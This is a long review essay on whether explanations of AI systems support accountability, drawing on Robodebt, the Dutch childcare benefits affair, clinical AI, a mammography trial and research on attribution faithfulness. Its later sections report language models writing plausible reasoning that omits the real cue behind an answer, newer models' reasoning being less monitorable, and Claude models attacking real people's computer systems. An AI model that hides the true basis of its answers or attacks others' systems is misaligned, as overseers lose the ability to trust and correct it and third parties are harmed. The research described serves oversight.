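Australia's Robodebt scheme comes close to being that test, though it did not use machine learning. The government began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme relied heavily on what the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme calls income averaging. Officials took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, but entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

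Suppose a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, truthfully reports no income, and receives the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging wrongly spreads her yearly income of $26,000 across all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, which would reduce her benefit to $50 a fortnight. She therefore appears to owe 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she received what she was entitled to.

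This error could be found without an explanation method, and many people were in a position to stop the scheme. Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed nor changed its practice, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, describes the commission's comments on the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's office as damning.

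The scheme therefore ran for more than four years. According to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the report's finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

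The consequences came slowly and fell mainly on taxpayers. After the Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, the government agreed in 2020 to a A$1.2 billion settlement, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The commission reported in July 2023 and referred several people for further investigation. The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along* noted the commission's view that elements of misfeasance in public office, the deliberate abuse of an official's powers, appeared to exist. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, but the government could not penalise those who had already left.

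Robodebt is relevant to machine learning because it is strong evidence that an understandable rule is not enough for accountability. When a complicated model causes harm, its defenders and critics can both blame its complexity. Robodebt's rule was simple, and officials still ignored the people who pointed out what was wrong with it. The officials had to explain themselves only when the courts, and later a royal commission with power to summon witnesses, made them.

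The case is weaker evidence that explanation does not matter. Debt notices did not make the averaging clear to recipients, and some paid because they could not tell what they had done wrong. The rule's simplicity also helped lawyers and academics show that it was mistaken. The Conversation credits the eventual remedy to community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid, all of which would have been harder if nobody could follow the system.

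### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From about 2005 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. It often demanded back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past applications, to choose which applications its staff should check. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the staff who checked the highest-scoring applications received no information about why the scores were high.

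An explanation of the scores could have warned those staff that nationality was raising them. But the demand for full repayment came from a harsh interpretation of the law, not from the model. The tax authority applied that interpretation openly, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Anyone could have understood that part of the system, and several people objected to it or to the way officials treated parents. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the tax authority's legal advisers wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, which her superiors set aside.

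*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament, which had passed the law, and the judges who had upheld the strict interpretation of it. This is an unusual case of the problem of many hands, because the forums that should have protected the parents were among those responsible. The government resigned in January 2021, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the next election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million, partly for using nationality in the risk model, but that was a payment from one part of the state to another. Compensation started at €30,000 for each affected parent and has cost several billion euros.

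Explanation matters more in the Dutch case than in Robodebt, because staff who knew about the nationality input might have questioned it. It is hard to say how many parents this would have saved. A fairer choice of whom to check would have protected some foreign parents, but anyone the staff checked would still have faced a demand for full repayment.

### Accountability gaps in clinical AI

A hospital usually buys a model from a company and a doctor uses it on a patient, so nobody may be clearly responsible for checking it. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls this an "accountability vacuum". Even where laws apply, it can be unclear who has the task of choosing, testing, monitoring and correcting a system, and whether they actually do it. The article is a perspective that argues from four selected cases, which other investigators had documented.

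- IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal company documents described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. Doctors at a single New York hospital had trained it largely on hypothetical patients.
- The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospitals about a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it independently in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it.
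- In Thailand, Google tested a system that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. In clinics with poor lighting, nurses could not always take good enough photographs, and the system rejected about a fifth of them. Some patients then had to travel to another clinic.
- An American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Because hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, it underestimated the black patients' needs. Researchers calculated in 2019 that correcting this would raise the share of black patients among those it selected from 18% to 47%.

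The main faults in these examples lay in the training cases, the lack of independent testing, the conditions in the clinics, and the decision to predict cost instead of illness, rather than in how the models reached particular outputs. A feature attribution for one patient in the American system could have been perfectly accurate and still not shown that cost was the wrong target. The researchers found the error by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health records, which few outsiders can see.

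Agyei proposes assigning duties at every stage of a system's life, including a duty to investigate incidents, tell patients what happened and offer them redress. The article distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and oversight by regulators, because a gap in one can persist even if the others work. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI in hospitals, makes a similar distinction and finds that each kind remains poorly specified. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but nobody had settled who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

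Doctors have started to press for a clearer division of responsibility. In autumn 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework that gives separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that shift the cost of claims from one party to another (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). A vendor that can pass these costs to its customers has ownership without liability in Nissenbaum's sense. Doctors have an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but their complaint may still be valid.

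### Whether a forum can do without an explanation

Defenders of explanation can accept that it isn't sufficient for accountability and still hold that it is necessary. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* describes a case in which a triage tool classifies a patient's chest pain as non-urgent and the patient then has a heart attack. The doctor who followed the tool, the company that built it and the clinic that bought it could each be to blame. A forum that cannot find out why the tool gave that answer may be unable to decide who is responsible. The company looks responsible if the tool ignored a symptom that the doctor had entered, but if the doctor never entered it, the fault may lie with the doctor or whoever designed the form.

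Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that it may be unfair to blame doctors for following a system whose reasoning they can't see. People usually blame someone for a decision only if that person had some control over it and understood what they were doing. These doctors have less control and understanding, so a forum that blames them may be punishing them for something they could not have prevented.

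Manuele Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, thinks that only some kinds of explanation meet this need. To contest a decision, a person must be able to point to a particular step in the reasoning and say why it is wrong. A post-hoc explanation is an approximation made by a separate method, so if the person challenged it, the organisation could reply that the model did something else. For decisions about who is entitled to a benefit, Leonelli proposes that a language model should only extract facts, such as income, residence and employment, from a claimant's documents. A Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by probabilities, would then work out the result from those facts. Experts would specify the network in advance, and a claimant could appeal against any part of it.

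This would give an appeal tribunal something definite to examine. However, Leonelli's paper sets out an untested design and describes translating ordinary language into the network's variables as an unsolved problem. The design also could not force a department to stop using a faulty method after losing appeals. Robodebt's averaging step was as easy to identify and challenge as any part of such a network, and claimants who challenged it before the tribunal won, but the department kept using it for everybody else.

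Other researchers try to help a forum by analysing a system's behaviour after an accident. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures how far an autonomous system's choices could have affected the chance of harm, and how close it came to the most harmful choices available. Suppose a car could have made the probability of hitting a pedestrian anything from 10% to 60%, and its driving policy made it 20%. The car had considerable influence over the outcome, but its policy was only a fifth of the way from the safest behaviour to the most dangerous. Cano Córdoba calls this fraction an "intention quotient". The name is unfortunate, because attributing intentions to a car makes it easier to blame the car. But the measure could help a court decide whether to look for the fault in the car's design or in circumstances that no driving policy could have changed.

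Bryson's comparison with banks still counts against the strongest version of the claim. Courts assign blame to a person without knowing what happened in that person's brain, and the Dutch data protection authority could condemn the use of nationality without an explanation of any one parent's score. For a fault that affects many people, a forum may need only the list of inputs, the target the model predicts and a comparison of results. The case of the patient with chest pain is different because the question is why the tool gave one particular answer. To decide such a case, a forum needs an explanation faithful to the model, because an unfaithful one could lead it to blame the wrong party.

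## The case for tested reliability instead of explanation

Some philosophers and computer scientists think people can rely on a system if tests show that it works, even without an explanation of its outputs or the mechanism behind them. In their view, test results should settle whether a clinic uses a triage tool, a decision the clinic has to make before anyone can ask why the tool misjudged one patient's chest pain.

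### The comparison with medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential version of this argument in 2019. People who demand explanations tend to have in mind an expert like a structural engineer, who understands the forces on a bridge well enough to say why it will stand. Doctors rarely have that kind of understanding. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why they should work. In one trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than in the control group.

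London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, a careful test is better evidence than a good theory. Choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths, and London calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice".

London reconsiders a case that others cite in favour of interpretable models. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than other patients, because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care and the treatment was saving them. The researchers chose a less accurate but readable model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needs intensive care. London would therefore have regulators approve a model for a specific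 task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition.

This is a good reply, but someone had to notice that the data were wrong for the question. The researchers noticed because a readable model trained on the same data had learned the same rule about asthma. The network would have scored well on a test of accuracy on past patients.

### Telling reliability from luck

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a version called computational reliabilism to medical AI. In their hypothetical example, staff using a system that calculates chemotherapy doses are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system gets doses right most of the time. A reliable system's next results are more likely to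 be right than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far.

Only a long record can rule out luck. A system that gets one dose in five wrong still has about an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right. After 300 correct doses in a row, staff could be fairly confident that the error rate was below about 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would get 300 in a row right only about 5% of the time. This estimate applies to future patients only if they resemble past ones.

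Durán and Jongsma also accept other kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can check the software against known solutions and experimental data, and test whether a result is an artefact of the model's simplifications. Hospitals can look at how similar systems have performed, and experts can judge the results.

Durán and Jongsma object that explanation methods only shift the problem of trust to a second algorithm. If a second algorithm draws a heat map of what the first one did, the doctor has to trust the second, which may be just as hard to check. This objection does not apply to a model that people can read directly, such as Rudin's arrest score. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent. They say that their approach does not require insight into a model's workings, but later call such insight necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. The claim that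 insight is one more piece of evidence would be easier to defend.

On this view, reliability does not settle what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first. Doctors have to weigh the risks of treatment to choose between these options, and knowing how the algorithm works wouldn't help them much.

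### Pursuing the goals directly

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, they may overlook other ways to reach those goals. The audits of programs that guessed people's sex from photographs fit this argument, since the programs improved without anyone explaining their outputs.

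Krishnan also doubts that an account of how a network works would justify its answer. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability* quotes the paper's comparison with asking somebody why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability, and one good reason to keep it is that auditors can test directly only for goals somebody has thought of. The audits would have missed the problem if nobody had thought to compare skin tones, and this kind of gap worries Doshi-Velez and Kim.

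Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, propose that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, whether or not they can see how it reached that decision. A lender might justify refusing a loan, for example, by showing that the repayments would exceed the applicant's income. Such a justification requires more than reliability, because a good record suggests that a decision is probably correct without showing why.

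### Certification by experts

Afroogh and colleagues also want tests to replace explanations, but only post-hoc ones meant to give users the right level of trust in complex models, such as large language models. They do not object to interpretable models, and they want developers to keep studying the insides of black boxes to debug and steer them.

One argument for relying on testing instead of explanation is that a post-hoc explanation of a complex model cannot be both faithful and understandable. If it is detailed enough to be faithful, it overwhelms users, and if it is simple enough to follow, it leaves out or misstates what the model does. A second argument builds on Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would leave no need for the black box. If the explanation is imperfect, people need another to show how it relates to the model, then perhaps a third, and so on without end.

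An incomplete explanation can still be useful, so this argument proves less than it seems to. A road map leaves out most of the landscape, but drivers don't need a second map of what is missing. A counterfactual explanation can even be both exactly true and easy to understand. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximations can help doctors understand how a system behaves and make more accurate decisions with it. Whether they do so in practice needs to be tested in experiments.

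Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in each field verify systems instead. They would design standard tests, compare predictions with real outcomes, certify how well a system performs under stated conditions, and keep checking its accuracy. Ordinary users would rely on the experts, much as patients take a prescription without understanding pharmacology. Their example is acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades because clinical tests showed that it works, although scientists still do not fully understand how. For AI agents that choose their own tools and steps, Afroogh and colleagues want tamper-resistant records of what the agents did, because an explanation written afterwards may leave out important steps.

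The drug comparison also shows why understanding matters. Doctors know how an acetaminophen overdose damages the liver, and that knowledge led to an antidote. A company can also replace a model overnight, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their proposal: experts have biases, certification could delay useful systems, powerful interests could take control of the process, and some people may have no access to certified experts.

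### A randomised trial of breast screening

A Swedish trial shows what testing can achieve without an explanation. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

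| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all those found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found after screening had missed them, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the rate of these cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reported a 12%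 reduction without this qualification.

The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that screening with AI found about 80 more cancers than screening without it (about 340 versus 260), but only about 11 fewer interval cancers turned up later (about 82 versus 93). Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the trial ended, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help to distinguish these cases, but an explanation of the AI's outputs could not.

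The researchers assigned each woman to a group at random, so the groups should have been similar in age, health and everything else that affects detection. The difference in detection is therefore good evidence that using the AI caused it. The researchers did not need a causal graph or a theory of what the network responds to in order to reach this conclusion.

The trial also tested the whole arrangement, including how radiologists behaved when working with the AI. An explanation of one mammogram might correctly identify the spot that led the AI to flag the image, but it could not show how many cancers the system misses or whether radiologists become careless with images that the AI rates as low-risk. Afroogh and colleagues add that a map highlighting a lesion does not help a radiologist who has already found it and is deciding on a biopsy. However, the trial did not compare versions with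 and without explanations, so it does not show whether explanations would have improved the results.

### When conditions change or nobody has run a trial

A trial's results apply most directly to the system and setting that the researchers tested. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software used in a mammography trial as Transpara version 1.7.0. The trial began enrolling women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. A hospital that uses a later version or different X-ray machines, or screens a different age group, has to judge whether the results still apply.

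Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings. For example, anyone who knew that the X-ray network relied on the word "portable" could predict where it would fail. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies by place, noting that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the New York hospital that trained it and at a hospital in Copenhagen.

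London proposes testing systems on data from several settings, finding the limits beyond which they become inaccurate, and continuing to audit them after release. This should catch many failures, but only once the outcomes are known, which can take two years in breast screening. An explanation could give an earlier warning if it is faithful to the model.

Trials are also rare. Allegretto described the Swedish trial as the only randomised one of its kind at the time, and hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before it performed poorly in an independent test. Supporters of testing can reply that this is a reason to run more trials, because a plausible explanation does not make an untested system safe. This is convincing for medicine, where doctors can usually find out what happened to the patient. Testing is harder in lending, because a lender learns whether its borrowers repay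 but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. To measure how often it wrongly refuses people, it would have to lend to some applicants whom it would normally turn down.

### What individuals are owed

Even with AI, screening missed about one in five of the cancers that doctors eventually found. A woman whose cancer was missed can be reassured by the trial that the programme was a reasonable choice, but she can't learn from it whether somebody made an avoidable mistake. A hospital might be able to find out by looking at her mammogram again and checking who read it.

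Average accuracy is a weaker defence when an institution decides what someone is entitled to. Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to present their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. The argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people cannot freely leave. Vredenburgh thinks these institutions owe people an account of the rules behind their decisions and the justification for them, and that the burden of providing it is tolerable.

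Seth Lazar argues, as MINT Research summarises in *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, that those with political power over others must use it in a way that people can widely know about and challenge. Opaque systems may make this impossible. If Vredenburgh or Lazar is right, even a perfectly accurate benefits system could wrong people by keeping its rules secret.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The disagreement matters less for breast screening, which women can decline, than for courts or welfare offices. Even in those settings, Vredenburgh's argument may not require explaining every output. A welfare office could publish its eligibility rules, tell each rejected claimant which rule she failed to meet, and let her contest the finding. It could still use an opaque model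 to extract facts from her documents, as Leonelli proposes, as long as a person could check those facts.

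## Do explanations report what the model does?

A claimant who is told which published rule she failed can look it up and check whether the decision was right. If an opaque model decided her case, the explanation she gets comes from a separate method or from text the model generated, and she can't easily tell whether it is true. Auditors looking for discrimination and tribunals tracing the source of a mistake have the same difficulty. If explanations often misdescribe what models compute, they are a poor basis for fairness or accountability, even when they are clear.

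Researchers seldom know the true reason for an output, so they test the faithfulness of explanations indirectly, mostly in four ways.

- They replace the model's weights, the internal numbers it learned in training, with random ones. The explanation should change, because the model it described no longer exists.
- They delete or blur the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. The model's performance should suffer.
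- They plant a cue in the data, so that some models learn to rely on it and others don't. The explanations should differ between these models.
- They alter a part inside the model that matters according to the explanation. The output should change as the explanation predicts.

### Heat maps and random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat maps that are supposed to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. They randomised a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each step. With two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the map hardly changed however much of the network they randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model. The plain gradient, which measures how strongly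 the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed the test.

Integrated Gradients adds up the model's responses to small changes on the way from a reference image, often a black one, to the real one. Its maps still looked like the original bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, so someone who looked only at the shape would have noticed nothing wrong. But the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer lost its connection to the original almost immediately.

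Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and compared networks that had learned to recognise different ones. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the object that each network used. A picture of one bird may be a poor test, because almost any network will respond to the bird's outline.

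Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Such conflicts let a lender choose the explanation that suits it, though they don't prove that any particular method is unfaithful, since the methods may measure different things.

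### Planted watermarks

The best-known success for heat maps came in 2019, when researchers reported that one had highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The classifier had been using the watermark to recognise horses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the map highlighted the watermark because the classifier used it or only because it was easy to see.

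One experiment used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, in three versions. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it was useless. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Given a random dog and a random cat, they rated the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time when the watermark was a clue, but only 79% of the time when it wasn't. Networks trained on the second version scored about 89% in either case.

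The heat maps barely reflected whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training. Five common methods typically gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of the average part of the image, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while its usefulness in training explained 2% to 3%. When the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, even though the pictures looked the same as before and the networks were about as accurate.

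This weakens Rudin's suggestion that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the X-ray network's use of the word "portable". A heat map might well have highlighted the word, but it might have done the same for a network that ignored it. However, Clark and colleagues looked only at how much importance the maps assigned, not at whether it counted for or against a class. Maps with positive and negative signs might do better, since Adebayo and colleagues found that the signs responded to randomisation when the shapes did not. The experiments also provide little evidence about tables of data.

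### The same share for opposite behaviour

The most serious challenge for tables is a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It applies to methods that meet two conditions. First, the inputs' shares must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for some comparison group. Second, if the model just adds up separate effects, each input must get the share it would get if its own effect were the whole model. SHAP, which uses the Shapley formula, and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions.

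Suppose an analyst uses the shares to work out whether raising an input would raise the output. Let a be the probability that she says yes when the answer is yes, and b the probability that she says no when the answer is no, each measured on the model where she does worst. The theorem states that

a + b ≤ 1

She could reach 1 by tossing a coin or by always answering yes. The same limit applies when she asks whether the output depends on the input at all.

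An example with one input shows why. Lenders A and B both score people by income alone. Both give an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 50, and both have an average score of 40. Income is the only input, so its share must be 10 for both lenders. But around £30,000, lender A's score rises with income and lender B's falls. A model's builders can always produce such a pair by adjusting the scores of people who earn much more or much less. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs, provided the models are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, and the comparison group includes people unlike the applicant.

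The shares in this example correctly divide up the difference from the average, but many people want to know something else. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit, although values near zero do not establish this.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether their worst-case theorem matters for real networks, training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the shares to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

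The theorem leaves several options open. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient gives the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, an analyst can run the model on many altered inputs. One of the paper's examples tests whether changing any of ten inputs by 5% would move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs will catch over 90% of such cases without a false alarm. This favours counterfactual explanations, which come from trying altered inputs on the model itself. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, but that attribution to groups of inputs can work.

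### Credit for an input unrelated to the outcome

A further problem arises even in linear models, where the shares describe the calculation exactly. Suppose an illness raises blood pressure, and healthy blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age. Age has no connection with the illness. A model that estimates the effect of the illness should compute

effect = reading − 100 − age/2

For an 80-year-old with a reading of 140, the model's output is 140 − 100 − 40 = 0, so he is healthy. If the average patient is 60 and has a reading of 135, the average output is 5. SHAP starts from 5, adds 5 because his reading is above average, and subtracts 10 because he is older than average. Age gets the largest attribution, and a reader could easily conclude that old age protects people from the illness.

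Age is a suppressor variable here. It helps the model remove irrelevant variation from an input that predicts the outcome, although age itself does not predict it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list many methods that assign importance to suppressors, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations. They point out that deletion tests favour these explanations. Deleting age makes the model's predictions worse, so an explanation that emphasises age looks faithful.

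The explanation is faithful in one sense, because the calculation does use age. But the model uses age so that its output will not vary with age, and the explanation doesn't show this. The same could happen with a protected attribute. A hiring model may put weight on sex because sex predicts performance, or to correct a test score that sex distorts. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that, in practice, explanation methods can't distinguish suppressors from confounders. Using a readable model, as Rudin prefers, doesn't solve the problem either, since anyone who reads the formula above will see the same negative weight on age.

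Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the question an explanation answers, then test methods on artificial data where the correct answer is known. They propose a minimum requirement for purposes such as diagnosing models: an input should get credit only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This seems too strict as a general rule. If a machine fails whenever exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open at random half the time, neither valve predicts failure by itself. Together they predict it perfectly, so it would be odd to give them no credit.

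*cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring importance requires knowing what causes what. In the blood pressure example, age and illness are unrelated in the population, but both raise the reading. Among people with the same reading, older people are therefore less likely to be ill. This is why age matters, but nobody could learn that from the model's weights alone. Supporters of causal reasoning can fairly cite this as evidence.

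### Reasons that a language model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike with the usual post-hoc explanation, the model itself produces this text, and does so first, so the answer can depend on it. In a long calculation, the answer may have to depend on the text, because the model uses it to keep track of intermediate results. But the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

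Researchers can test explanations for omissions by planting a cue in the prompt. In 2023 Miles Turpin and co-authors showed language models solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). On the next question the models often chose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now obsolete, but the hiring tests in *Biases in the Blind Spot* show that the problem persists.

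An explanation can leave out one reason and still be right about the others. A model may have favoured a candidate for her experience, as it wrote, and also for her gender, which it did not mention. Researchers can test whether the written reasons mattered by cutting the text short or altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. If it never does, the answer did not depend on the text.

Newer models seem to rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which performs much better without it than earlier Claude models do. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that a reader can learn less from it about what the model is doing. These findings suggest that written reasoning covers less of the model's work, though they don't show that the stated reasons are more often false.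 Written reasoning is probably still good evidence when the model can't solve a problem without it, but there are fewer such problems as models improve.

### Interventions on internal parts

Explanations based on a network's internal features can be tested more directly. Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

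This is an unusually well-controlled intervention in Pearl's sense. Researchers can run the same network twice on the same question, alter one part and attribute any difference to it, whereas doctors can't rerun a patient's illness with one gene changed. Researchers also know every equation in the network, so no hidden confounder can explain the result. The Dallas experiment is therefore strong evidence that those features help to cause the answer, but weaker evidence that "Texas" is the right name for them, since the same result could also fit a slightly broader or narrower label.

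Another weakness is that researchers often study a stand-in for the network. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the network's internal activity from a list of features, but loses some information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that running a language model on the rebuilt activity of one layer usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A stand-in can also produce the right outputs by a different method from the network's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a July 2025 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, discusses this problem.

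More than one explanation can fit the same evidence, as a recent dispute shows. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped establish the standard explanation for neurons that mix unrelated concepts. It rested partly on a circuit in an image network, where a car detector appeared to feed into neurons for dogs. He and his colleagues thought the network was storing the car concept there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He now reports that no later neuron recovers the concept, and regards the connection as ordinary generalisation. Both explanations fitted the original circuit, but they differed on whether later neurons would recover the car concept, which researchers could check.

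Cammarata believes that most neurons are understandable without a stand-in. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. A project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weak responses one counts. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how billions of connections between neurons produce an answer.

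### From complete accounts to useful ones

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why the Google DeepMind interpretability team he leads gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed a network's activity, and he doubts he learned much from it. The team then tried using the autoencoders for specific tasks. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

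Nanda's team now starts from a practical goal and looks for a task that seems relevant to it and can be measured on current models. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they try to find a task that shows whether they have learned something true and useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's December 2025 statement, proposes to judge progress by empirical feedback.

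According to Lindsey's statement of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team now prioritises detecting problems that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Some of this work is forensic. For example, after Claude models attacked real people's computer systems, investigators needed to know what the models were representing internally when they acted.

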